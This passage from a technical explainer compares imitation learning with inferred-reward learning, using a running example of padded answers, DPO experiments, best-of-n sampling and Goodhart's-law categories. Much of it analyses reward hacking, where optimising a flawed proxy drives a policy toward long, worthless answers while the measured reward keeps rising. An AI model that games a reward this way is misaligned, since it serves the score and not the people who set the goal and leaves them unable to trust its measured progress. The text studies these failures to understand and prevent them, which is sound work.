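Likelihood still ranks AllB last. Reward plus entropy ranks it second, because a predictable policy loses only a limited amount of entropy bonus. The inferred reward alone ranks AllB first, so the two criteria agree on Match only when the entropy bonus is included.

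### Why the fitted reward reproduces the demonstrator's averages

The agreement comes from a general property of maximum-entropy rewards. Let $\phi(a)$ be a measurable feature of an answer, such as its length in hundreds of words, and let the reward be $w\phi(a)$. If $\bar\phi$ is the average of the feature in the records, the average log-likelihood per record is

$$\ell(w)=w\bar\phi-\log Z(w),\qquad Z(w)=\sum_a e^{w\phi(a)}.$$

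The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the feature's average under the softmax policy $\pi_w$, so

$$\ell'(w)=\bar\phi-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\phi].$$

At the maximum this derivative is zero, so the learner's average equals the demonstrator's. In the running example, the demonstrator's answers average 160 words. With $w=0$ the learner would give A and B equally often and average 150, so it raises $w$ until the average reaches 160, at $w=0.405$. With only two answers, the average length determines the whole policy, so the learner's policy must be Match.

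*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same calculation for whole trajectories. For tasks with many steps and chance events, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the values that a maximum-entropy demonstrator would assign to actions and states:

$$Q(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

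The reward weights are $\theta$, and an action's log-probability is $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. This equals the reward plus a potential-shaping term, so in the discounted sum of log-probabilities over a trajectory, the values of later states cancel, leaving the total discounted reward minus $V(s_0)$. The derivative of $V(s_0)$ with respect to $\theta$ is the learner's expected discounted features, so the gradient of this sum, averaged over the demonstrations, is again the demonstrator's average discounted features minus the learner's.

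The same policy is also the most random of all the policies that match the demonstrator's average features. The standard method for finding it assigns a multiplier to each feature mismatch, and these multipliers are the reward weights. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves this *duality* between the two problems for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It also follows that the likelihood has no lower local maxima where a learner could get stuck. In the running example, Match's average log-likelihood per record is −0.673 and its entropy is 0.673.

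With a finite set of demonstrations, the match is only approximate in tasks with chance events, because the values cancel exactly only if each next state appears in its true proportion. Gleave and Toyer also warn against a simpler formula, which multiplies the probability of a trajectory's chance events by the exponential of its return. It works in deterministic environments, but in others it treats chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Suppose a safe route is worth 1, while a shortcut is worth 10 if it succeeds, which happens 1% of the time, and 0 if it fails. The formula predicts that the agent will complete the shortcut 98% of the time.

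Matching averages is also weaker than matching behaviour. If the learner wrongly believed that the demonstrator could have given C, the reward proportional to length would lead it to give A 58% of the time, B 40% and C 2%. Its answers would still average 160 words, but its true value would be 0.86 instead of 0.92. Equal averages guarantee equal value only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features whose averages match, and true value here is not proportional to length.

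### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

The rewards a learner considers determine which aspects of behaviour it matches. Ho and Ermon (2016) derived this relationship for maximum causal entropy IRL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They asked why a learner should infer a reward if the goal is only to act like the demonstrator, and showed how to find, without computing the reward, the policy that IRL followed by reinforcement learning would produce.

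They use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. In their version of IRL, the learner looks for a cost function $c$ that makes the demonstrator do well compared with every other policy, and pays a penalty $\psi(c)$ that discourages some cost functions. This penalty is the *regulariser*. If the learner then optimises the inferred cost with the entropy bonus, the result is the policy that minimises

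$$-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\mu_\pi-\mu_E),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\sup_c\,\big(c\cdot x-\psi(c)\big),$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator. To calculate $\psi^*$, we look for the cost function under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator, after subtracting the penalty.

The proof treats learning as a game in which a player picks the policy and an opponent picks the cost. At the equilibrium, neither can improve by changing only their own choice. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the opponent's equilibrium choice, and reinforcement learning finds the player's. The game has the same solution whichever side moves first, so we can solve for the policy without first finding the cost.

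Each regulariser measures mismatch differently. Here are the mismatches with the demonstrator in the running example, if C is available and we leave out the entropy bonus.

| Costs that the learner considers | Measure of mismatch | Leak | AllB | AllC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cost, with no penalty | Zero for an exact match, otherwise infinite | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Proportional to length, at most 1 per 100 words either way | Difference in average length, in hundreds of words | 0.084 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
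| Any negative cost, with Ho and Ermon's penalty | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.007 | 0.33 | 1.39 |

If the learner considers every cost without penalty, it must reproduce the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly, because a large enough cost can magnify any difference. But most pairs of state and action never occur in a finite data set, so a policy that matched the data exactly would exclude them all just because data are lacking. If the cost can depend only on length, many policies tie. For example, a policy that gives A 14 times in 15 and C once in 15 also averages 160 words, but its true value is only 0.75. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average, is finite for every policy and zero only for an exact match.

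This divergence also leads to a practical algorithm, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). A classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the learner trains to make them harder to tell apart. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On a humanoid figure, GAIL performed as well as the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of that performance. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target. On a four-legged figure, two methods that matched hand-chosen features did worse than random actions.

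Besides its measure of mismatch, GAIL had the advantage that, unlike behaviour cloning, it could practise in the environment. It needed about as much practice as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

### What breaks the agreement

The inferred reward in the running example leads to Match only under the conditions in which the learner fitted it.

| Answers available | Randomness | A | B | C | True value |
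|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | as fitted | 40% | 60% | – | 0.92 |
| A and B | sharpness doubled | 31% | 69% | – | 0.94 |
| A, B and C | as fitted | 2% | 4% | 94% | 0.06 |

Doubling the sharpness means doubling every reward before applying the softmax. This squares the odds of B against A, from 1.5 to 2.25, and improves the policy because the inferred reward correctly ranks B above A. Adding C makes the policy much worse even without extra sharpness, because C is 800 words longer than B and the softmax makes it about 26 times as likely as B. A policy that kept copying the recorded frequencies would still have a value of 0.92.

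The two methods can also pick different policies when the way the environment works changes. Suppose the door that a demonstrator always went through to reach the kitchen is now locked. An imitator may keep trying the handle. A learner that infers rewards can find another way in, but only if it inferred a reward for being in the kitchen and not for using the door.

Finally, the two methods can disagree if the learner can't represent the best policy. An imitator restricted to AllB and a policy that pads nine times in ten chose the padding policy, which had the higher likelihood. With the same two options, a learner that uses the maximum-entropy centroid as its reward chooses AllB, because reward plus entropy is −0.51 for AllB and −3.8 for the padding policy. Both methods use the same ten records, and without the restriction both would have chosen policies close to Match.

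### The puzzle of the detour

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies a related question about fine-tuning language models. Its data are mainly preferences, in which a person marks the better of two outputs. Developers can fit a policy directly to these choices, as in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), or train a *reward model* on them and then use it to judge new outputs from the policy. Surprisingly, the two-stage method usually works better.

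Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two methods give the same policy. Any policy defines a reward for a complete output, namely the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_h\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h).$$

A learner that maximises this reward plus entropy produces each output $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_\pi(\xi)}$. This quantity is the output's probability under $\pi$, so the learner recovers $\pi$. If the reward models considered are exactly the rewards of this form, then the reward that best fits the preferences corresponds to the policy that best fits them, and the second stage recovers that policy. The result holds for any amount of data if the optimisation is exact. A similar theorem covers learners that must stay close to a reference policy, provided that the policy class contains the relevant optimal policies.

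Information theory implies that a reward model trained on preferences can't contain more information about people's judgements than the preferences do. Labelling new outputs with the same reward model adds no information about those judgements either.

### Testing six explanations

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* measured the gap by training Pythia language models to summarise forum posts. The models first learned by imitation from about 117,000 examples and then trained on about 93,000 preferences. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and used the same preferences. In the two-stage method (online DPO), the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o then judged how often the final policy's summary was better than a human-written one. These win rates are averaged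 over three training runs.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from imitation | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO won at both sizes, although it used no additional human data. Extra training does not explain this, because online DPO starting from imitation took as many steps as one pass of offline DPO. The policy also improved on a measure that did not involve GPT-4o, so it is less likely to have been merely exploiting the judge.

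The researchers considered five other explanations before proposing their own.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence from Swamy and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A policy's own outputs are especially informative | The labels came from a reward model trained on the old data, so they added no information about preferences |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy close to its starting point | Both methods used the same regulariser, and the gap remained |
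| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still helped when all the training summaries came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

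The remaining explanation is that checking a summary is easier than writing one, a difference the researchers call a *generation-verification gap*. For example, a learner could recognise a good route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To produce such a route from anywhere, it must know which way to turn at every junction. The researchers argue that this gap is the best explanation, but they do not claim to have ruled out all the others.

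Neural networks may learn simple functions from less data, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Reward training would then tend to find a simple reward, and the second stage would consider only policies optimal for simple rewards. Fitting the policy directly searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the learner can represent the optimal policies for a chosen set of simple rewards, the two-stage method selects the most likely of those policies. The two-stage method would therefore gain from a restriction on the policies, which the ideal equivalence rules out.

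A policy and its reward can carry the same information, yet one can be harder to learn than the other. The log-probability of each token depends on everything that could follow it, so a learner that fits these log-probabilities directly must learn the results of planning. A reward model scores only the finished output, and the planning is done by reinforcement learning.

Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. The researchers then looked for tasks where the gap between offline and online DPO should disappear. When the models wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, offline DPO had a win rate of 21.9% and online DPO 23.2%. In another test, the reward was a summary's word overlap with a hidden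 reference text. Judging perfectly would require having that text, which could then be copied as the summary. The average overlap score was 0.354 for offline DPO, 0.352 for online DPO and 0.358 for a second pass of offline DPO.

These tests could have contradicted the explanation and did not, but they covered only one kind of task and fairly small models. If the explanation is right, the gap should eventually close with more data. It stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points across the data sizes the researchers tried, possibly because all of these were too small.

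### From preferences to demonstrations

The equivalence argument also applies to demonstrations. If the reward can be the log-probability of any policy in the class, then fitting it to demonstrations by likelihood is behaviour cloning, and optimising it with the entropy bonus returns the imitator. Swamy and colleagues also prove a result specifically for demonstrations. It concerns a version of *self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which treats each demonstration as preferred to an output that the learner wrote itself. If the loss is linear, the learner's own outputs have no effect on the average update, because

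$$\sum_\xi \pi(\xi)\,\nabla\log\pi(\xi)=\nabla\sum_\xi\pi(\xi)=\nabla 1=0.$$

The update is then the same as in ordinary imitation for any policy class, so generating outputs for comparison isn't enough to improve on imitation with this loss.

The generation-verification explanation could also apply to demonstrations. Ng and Russell had already argued for IRL on the grounds that a reward is often simpler than the behaviour it produces. The explanation is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that no method beats behaviour cloning for every policy class, since a simple reward is an additional assumption about the class. But the summarisation experiments did not test the explanation on demonstrations, and the imitation-only models in the table had not seen the preferences, so their low win rates are not evidence for it.

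Preferences also include a rejected alternative, which demonstrations lack. A few comparisons in which people chose A over C would have counted against a reward that increases with length, but the ten records contain none. Favoring simple rewards would not have prevented the learner from choosing C either, because the length reward is about as simple as a reward can be.

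## Why does harder optimisation affect imitation and inferred rewards differently?

The two methods agreed on Match only at the level of randomness for which the learner had fitted the reward, and they disagree when the learner optimises harder. Raising imitation likelihood brings a policy closer to the demonstrator until the likelihood can rise no further, but raising an inferred reward can take the policy as far from the demonstrator as the environment allows. Three separate differences contribute to this: the shape of each score, what a high score guarantees, and the situations in which the learner computes it.

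### A peak and a slope

Karwowski and colleagues show that the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and that each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Any other policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners. Because expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, that policy's expected reward is the same weighted average of the corners' expected rewards. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some corner is always optimal.

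In the running example, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are AllB, AllC and the policy that always gives A. Match lies on the side between always-A and AllB, and Leak lies just inside the triangle, near that side. The inferred reward proportional to length increases across the whole triangle towards AllC. Starting from Match, each percentage point of padding adds the same 0.034 to the expected inferred reward.

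If a policy gives only A and B, raising B's share increases the likelihood score up to a peak and then lowers it, while the inferred reward rises at a constant rate. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.15 to the likelihood score, and going from 55% to 60% adds 0.05. Going from 60% to 65% subtracts 0.05, because the policy then gives B more often than the demonstrator, whose share was 60%. Each of these steps adds 0.02 to the inferred reward.

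Small errors also affect the two shapes differently. An eleventh record showing B would move the peak of the likelihood from 60% to 64%. But if the inferred reward for C were 0.80, just below B's 0.81, an error of 0.02 could move the optimum from AllB, the best policy, to AllC, the worst.

True value is also linear, and its maximum is at a corner too, AllB. A learner with the right reward should go there, and maximising likelihood will never lead it there. But if the reward is wrong, nothing in a linear score slows the learner's move to the wrong corner. An entropy bonus, like the one in the previous section, does hold the policy back from the corners, but one common way to optimise harder is to shrink that bonus.

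### What a high score guarantees

A policy that acts almost like the demonstrator must do almost as well, whatever the true reward is. To make this exact, let $P_\pi(\tau)$ and $P_E(\tau)$ be the probabilities that the policy and the demonstrator produce the trajectory $\tau$. The *total variation distance* between them is

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_\tau\big|P_\pi(\tau)-P_E(\tau)\big|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for behaviour with no trajectory in common. Suppose the return $G(\tau)$ always lies between $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$. The demonstrator's advantage in expected return is then

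$$\sum_\tau\big(P_E-P_\pi\big)\big(G-G_{\min}\big)\;\le\;(G_{\max}-G_{\min})\sum_{\tau:\,P_E>P_\pi}\big(P_E-P_\pi\big)\;=\;d\,(G_{\max}-G_{\min}).$$

Subtracting $G_{\min}$ from every return doesn't change the difference in expected return, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. To get the inequality, we drop the trajectories that the policy produces more often than the demonstrator does, whose terms can only lower the sum, and replace every remaining return with the largest possible one. The remaining differences in probability add up to $d$.

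A policy at distance $d$ loses at most $d$ times the range of returns. Leak is at distance 0.01 from Match and true values run from 0 to 1, so it can lose at most 0.01. It actually loses 0.0092. Foster and colleagues consider a total variation bound trivial and use squared Hellinger distance because it gives a bound on the shortfall that shrinks faster as data accumulate. The total variation bound is enough here because it holds for every reward function with the same range, including one that nobody has written down.

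Pinsker's inequality connects this to likelihood. It states that $d\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and a policy's KL divergence from the records is its shortfall in likelihood score divided by the number of records. If $L_{\max}$ is the best possible score and returns lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{L_{\max}-L(\pi)}{2N}}.$$

For Leak, this gives the limit of 0.07 mentioned earlier. For the policy that pads half the time, which scores −13.66, it gives a limit of 0.59, and the real loss is 0.46. Raising the likelihood therefore lowers the limit on how bad the policy can be, even though the learner has no access to the true values.

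This limit is relative to the recorded frequencies. If the demonstrator really gave B 70% of the time, and the recorded 60% was partly luck, then Match is at distance 0.1 from the demonstrator, and we must add 0.1 to the possible loss. More records shrink that extra term. In long tasks, the distance is between whole trajectories, so small differences at each step add up.

Swapping the two policies leaves $d$ unchanged, so the same inequality also means that a policy at distance $d$ can *gain* at most $d$ times the range. The bound that makes imitation safe therefore also limits how much it can improve on the demonstrator. AllB beats Match by 0.08, so it must be at least 0.08 away, and its actual distance is 0.4.

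A high inferred reward comes with no such limit. AllB has an inferred reward of 0.81 and a true value of 1, while AllC has an inferred reward of 4.05 and a true value of 0. In this example, a high inferred reward guarantees a low true value. Neither A nor B earns more than 0.81, so any policy that scores higher must pad sometimes. A policy that scores 2.43 has a true value of at most 0.5.

Inferred rewards also have a guarantee, but it needs a much stronger condition. If the inferred reward puts every policy's expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, then the policy that maximises it is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Up to $\varepsilon$ of that loss comes from overestimating the chosen policy's return, and up to another $\varepsilon$ from underestimating the best policy's return. A learner could then go far beyond the demonstrator. But we can use the records to confirm the condition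 only for behaviour they contain. Multiplying the true values by 2.03 and subtracting 1.22 preserves their ranking and makes them match the inferred rewards of A and B. On that scale, C's true value is −1.22 but its inferred reward is 4.05, an error of 5.27. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work on robust learning assumed a fixed limit on the error, and they found that in many realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

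### Where the learner computes each score

An imitator's score depends on ten records that it can't alter. It can change the probability it gives to each recorded answer, but not which answers the records contain. The expected inferred reward is an average over the policy's own behaviour, so a policy that changes its behaviour also changes the cases that count. The error in its score is

$$J(\pi,\hat R)-J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\big(\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)\big),$$

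where $\hat R$ is the inferred reward and $R$ the true one. The policy sets the weights $\mu_\pi$. If $\hat R$ is too high somewhere, a policy can raise its score by going there more often, and training finds such places in the same way that it finds good ones.

The error of 5.27 makes up AllC's entire score but has no effect on Match's, because Match gives the padded answer zero weight. Testing the reward on more records from the same demonstrator would not reveal the problem, because the reward already predicts the choice between A and B perfectly and no new record would contain C.

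Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy can still diverge from that reward without limit at state-action pairs the base policy rarely or never reaches. With Match as the base policy, the correlation between inferred reward and true value is 1. With Leak as the base policy, one padded answer in a hundred is enough to lower the correlation to −0.22, which makes the inferred reward a misleading proxy.

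These three differences can occur separately. Suppose the learner maximised the expected number of records that its answers match. This score is linear, so its maximum is at a corner, but the learner computes it on fixed records. Match scores 5.2, AllB 6 and AllC 0, so hard optimisation leads to AllB and never to padding. If the demonstrator had preferred the worse answer, hard optimisation would have led to always giving that one. GAIL, the adversarial method from the previous section, instead scores the learner on its own behaviour, but the score is best when that behaviour matches the demonstrator's. Neither score rewards a policy for moving towards behaviour that the records don't cover. The length reward does, because it keeps rising as the policy moves away from the demonstrator's, and the learner evaluates it on whatever the policy does.

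### Drawing more answers and keeping the best

*Best-of-n* is a simple way to apply optimisation pressure gradually. The learner draws $n$ answers from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose it draws from Leak and scores answers by inferred reward, which is always highest for the longest answer.

The result is a padded answer unless all $n$ draws avoid C, which happens with probability $0.99^n$. It is A only if every draw is A, which has probability $0.396^n$. In all other cases it is B. The true value is therefore

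$$0.99^n-0.2\times0.396^n,$$

where the second term accounts for A being worth 0.2 less than B.

| Draws | Share of padded answers | Inferred reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.68 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.88 | 0.958 |
| 9 | 9% | 1.09 | 0.913 |
| 100 | 63% | 2.86 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 99% | 4.03 | 0.007 |

With two draws the policy surpasses the demonstrator's 0.92, and with three it reaches its peak. It improves at first because the inferred reward correctly ranks B above A, and a few draws are usually enough to find a B but not a C. By nine draws the policy is back below the demonstrator, by ten it is worse than Leak was initially, and by 500 almost none of its value remains. The inferred reward rises throughout, so a learner that tracked only that reward would not detect the decline.

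Optimising likelihood instead, starting from the same policy, can raise Leak's score only by removing the padding. The true value is 0.919 with padding in one answer out of a thousand and 0.92 with none. Once the padding is gone, the score is at its maximum of −6.73 and improvement stops. Imitation therefore raises the true value by 0.009 and keeps that gain, while optimising the inferred reward raises it by at most 0.047 and then loses nearly everything.

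Which of these is preferable depends on whether anyone can tell when to stop optimising. The turning point at three draws depends on how often Leak pads. If it padded once in a thousand answers, the best number of draws would be six, with a true value of 0.993. If it never padded, so that the learner drew from Match, the true value would keep rising towards 1, because best-of-n can't select an answer the learner never draws. Optimising the same inferred reward harder is therefore harmless if the learner never draws padded answers but ruinous if it sometimes does, and the column of inferred rewards doesn't show where the true value peaks.

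*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the *hacking threshold*, and gives conditions under which the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation pressure grows. In the running example it changes direction exactly once, because the gain from replacing As with Bs shrinks by 60% with each additional draw, while the chance that one introduces padding hardly changes.

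A related condition comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the program accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is $p(1-q)$. At a moment when acceptance is rising, this share is falling if

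$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. Suppose a program accepts any answer of at least 200 words, and only B counts as correct. Going from five draws to six raises acceptance from 99.0% to 99.6%, but B's share falls from 94.1% to 93.8%. Almost all answers already pass, so there are few As left to replace, and the additional padding outweighs them.

When rewards have no ties, the collapse comes from the score rather than from best-of-n being a crude way to optimise. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that best-of-n is then close to the most efficient way to raise the score for a given amount of change. The selected answer beats a single draw with probability $n/(n+1)$, and the best-of-n policy has a KL divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$ from the original. No policy with the same divergence can raise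 that probability by more than about one percentage point.

The divergence formula can overstate how far the policy has moved if there are only a few possible answers. In one example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the divergence never exceeds log 2, however many answers the learner draws. In the running example, the formula gives 5.2 for 500 draws, but the true divergence is 4.5. It can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6, because Leak already gives the padded answer one time in a hundred.

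Some kinds of optimisation pressure produce no early rise in true value. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't matter that C scores five times as high as B. Suppose the learner instead multiplies each of Leak's probabilities by the exponential of the answer's inferred reward and rescales them to sum to 1. The size of the reward then matters, and the padded answer gains so much probability that the true value falls from 0.911 to 0.72. Even a tenth of that pressure lowers it to 0.909. The decline begins at once because inferred reward and true value are negatively correlated under Leak.

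### Steepest ascent on the polytope

The triangle is a special case of the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues use to explain why true value often rises before it falls. They measure how much two reward functions disagree by the angle between them, after discarding the parts of each that can't affect how policies compare. The angle is 0° exactly when the two functions rank all policies the same way, and 180° when the rankings are reversed. In the running example, the angle between inferred reward and true value is 0° if only A and B are available, and 163° if C is added.

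Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and training starts from a policy inside the polytope, such as one that acts at random. *Steepest ascent* moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the direction of the proxy itself, and because the angle is below 90°, moving that way also raises the true reward.

Sooner or later the path hits a face, because no policy can take an action with negative probability. It then turns and slides along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Moving this way may no longer raise the true reward. In two dimensions there is an exact *critical angle*, the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. Suppose it is 20°. If the true reward lies 10° from the proxy, on the side towards the perpendicular, sliding along the face still raises it.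 If it lies 30° away on that side, sliding lowers it even though the proxy still rises.

A path through a large polytope meets many faces, and each time it turns at one, the true reward may start to fall. The risk also grows along the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases, so the path meets later faces more nearly head-on and the critical angle shrinks. A proxy close enough to the true reward for the early turns may therefore be too far from it for later ones. This explains why the true reward can rise at first and then fall, even without cheating, deception or a change in the environment.

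Real training algorithms only approximate steepest ascent, so the researchers tested the prediction in the simulations from the first section. The grids had up to 14 by 14 squares, and some had a cliff to avoid. Each run used ten proxies of the form $(1-t)R_0+tR_1$, where $R_0$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is a second random reward function, both with a random share of their values set to zero. The researchers increased the optimisation pressure by either shrinking an entropy bonus or sharpening a Boltzmann policy.

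True reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, about equally often under both kinds of optimisation pressure. In further tests, drops were larger and tended to start earlier when the proxy was farther from the true reward. Agents that gave more weight to distant rewards also had larger drops. The number of available actions had a surprisingly strong effect, but the number of states had almost none, so the problem does not seem to lessen in larger environments.

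These proxies were random blends, whereas the reward in the running example is inferred from demonstrations. A blend's error is spread over the whole world. An inferred reward's error is likely to be small where the demonstrator went and could be any size elsewhere, so optimising it may bring more reliable early gains and larger later losses than optimising a blend.

### Stopping before the turn

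The same geometry suggests when to stop. Suppose the learner knows that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy. A step that makes an angle $\psi$ with the proxy might make an angle of up to $\psi+\theta$ with the true reward, and it can do harm only if that total exceeds 90°. Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule: stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\mu_{i+1}-\mu_i\rVert}<\sin\theta\times(\text{steepest possible slope}),$$

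where the left-hand side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement. If $\theta$ is 10°, the learner can continue until the gain falls to 17% of the steepest slope. At 30° it must stop at 50%. Because the gain per unit of distance only shrinks under steepest ascent, the stopping point is also the best one on the path for a learner who wants to guard against the worst true reward within the angle.

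The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smallest in the random worlds, where the median was close to zero, and largest in the worlds with a cliff. The rule stops when any one of the possible true rewards might begin to fall, even if nearly all the others would have kept rising.

The rule also needs a value for $\theta$. If the true angle is larger than the assumed one, the policy can end up as bad as it would without the rule. In the running example, a learner that compared its reward with the true reward only on A and B would find an angle of 0°, conclude that it never had to stop, and go all the way to AllC. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. For this to help here, the experts would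 also have to judge padded answers, which the demonstrations don't contain.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The geometry describes how a path goes wrong, but not why the proxy was wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any unusually high score is luck. Harder selection still improves the goal, but only by half as much as it raises the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the noise produces extreme values much more often than the goal does, the goal and the proxy can be negatively correlated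 among the highest scores. The error in the length reward resembles this second case when the learner draws from Leak, because the error is zero in 99 answers out of 100 and above 5 in the other.

Imitation is also open to regressional failure. A learner that picks, from many candidate policies, the one under which ten records are most likely also fits accidents of those records. This is overfitting, which the same paper counts as a form of Goodhart's law. The error is in the estimate of the demonstrator's habits, so it shrinks with more demonstrations, whereas more demonstrations of A and B would not correct the inferred reward for C.

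*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the proxy is too simple because the relationship looked simple in the observed range. The length reward, extended in a straight line from 200 words to 1,000, is an example. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. They give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for.

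Extremal failure best explains why the two methods differ under harder optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It observes that typical outputs avoid extremal failure, while excessive optimisation leaves the typical range. Maximising likelihood pulls a policy towards the demonstrator's typical behaviour, whereas a linear reward has its maximum at a corner, which may lie outside the range where anyone has checked the reward.

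*Causal* failure comes from acting on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case close to the running example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Whether padding counts as causal or extremal failure depends partly on how the learner optimises the proxy. Best-of-n only selects among answers that Leak would have written anyway, so its failure is extremal by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions. Training a policy to add words would change the length directly without adding information, which is causal failure. An imitator has less reason to pad its answers in either way, because adding words that the demonstrator did not use lowers its score.

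*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with its own goals, who exploits the proxy or responds to the incentive it creates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to observe this in its experiments because it judged its models too weak for such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. The demonstrator could also be this other agent. For example, someone who profits from long answers might choose to demonstrate slightly long ones. An imitator would copy that bias without increasing it, whereas a learner that inferred a preference for length could produce 1,000-word answers. The total variation bound does not protect against the bias itself, since it only keeps the policy close to the demonstrator, whether the demonstrator is good or bad.

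## How does imitation itself go wrong when pushed?

Imitation likelihood is also a proxy. It measures how well a policy predicts a finite set of records, while its trainer wants it to act well in situations that the records mostly don't contain. Moving towards actions that nobody demonstrated doesn't raise the likelihood, so an imitator avoids the collapse into padding. But harder training can still raise the likelihood while the policy's behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

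### Memorising the sample

Suppose the demonstrator in the running example gives A and B equally often, and the six Bs in ten were luck. Match fits that luck, so it scores −6.73 on the ten records, about 0.2 better than a fifty-fifty policy's −6.93. Ten new records contain five of each answer on average, so Match scores about −7.14 on them, about 0.2 worse than the fifty-fifty policy, which still scores −6.93.

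A flexible learner can overfit much more. If each record has a time stamp, a large network could memorise which answer came at which time and score zero, the highest possible, but it would have no memorised answer for a new time. Suppose the true frequencies are 40% and 60% after all, and at each new time the network picks A or B with those frequencies but gives its pick a probability of 99%. It then scores about −22 on ten new records, far below Match. Its true value is still 0.92 because it gives A and B as often as before. Overfitting does more damage when the right action depends on the situation, as in driving, because a memorised action may be wrong in a new state.

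The usual way to catch memorisation is to hold back some of the records and stop training when their likelihood starts to fall. But the held-back records come from the same demonstrator in the same kinds of situation, so they can't reveal errors that appear only when the learner acts for itself.

### Copying features that accompany good actions

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from video showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A network trained on video without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

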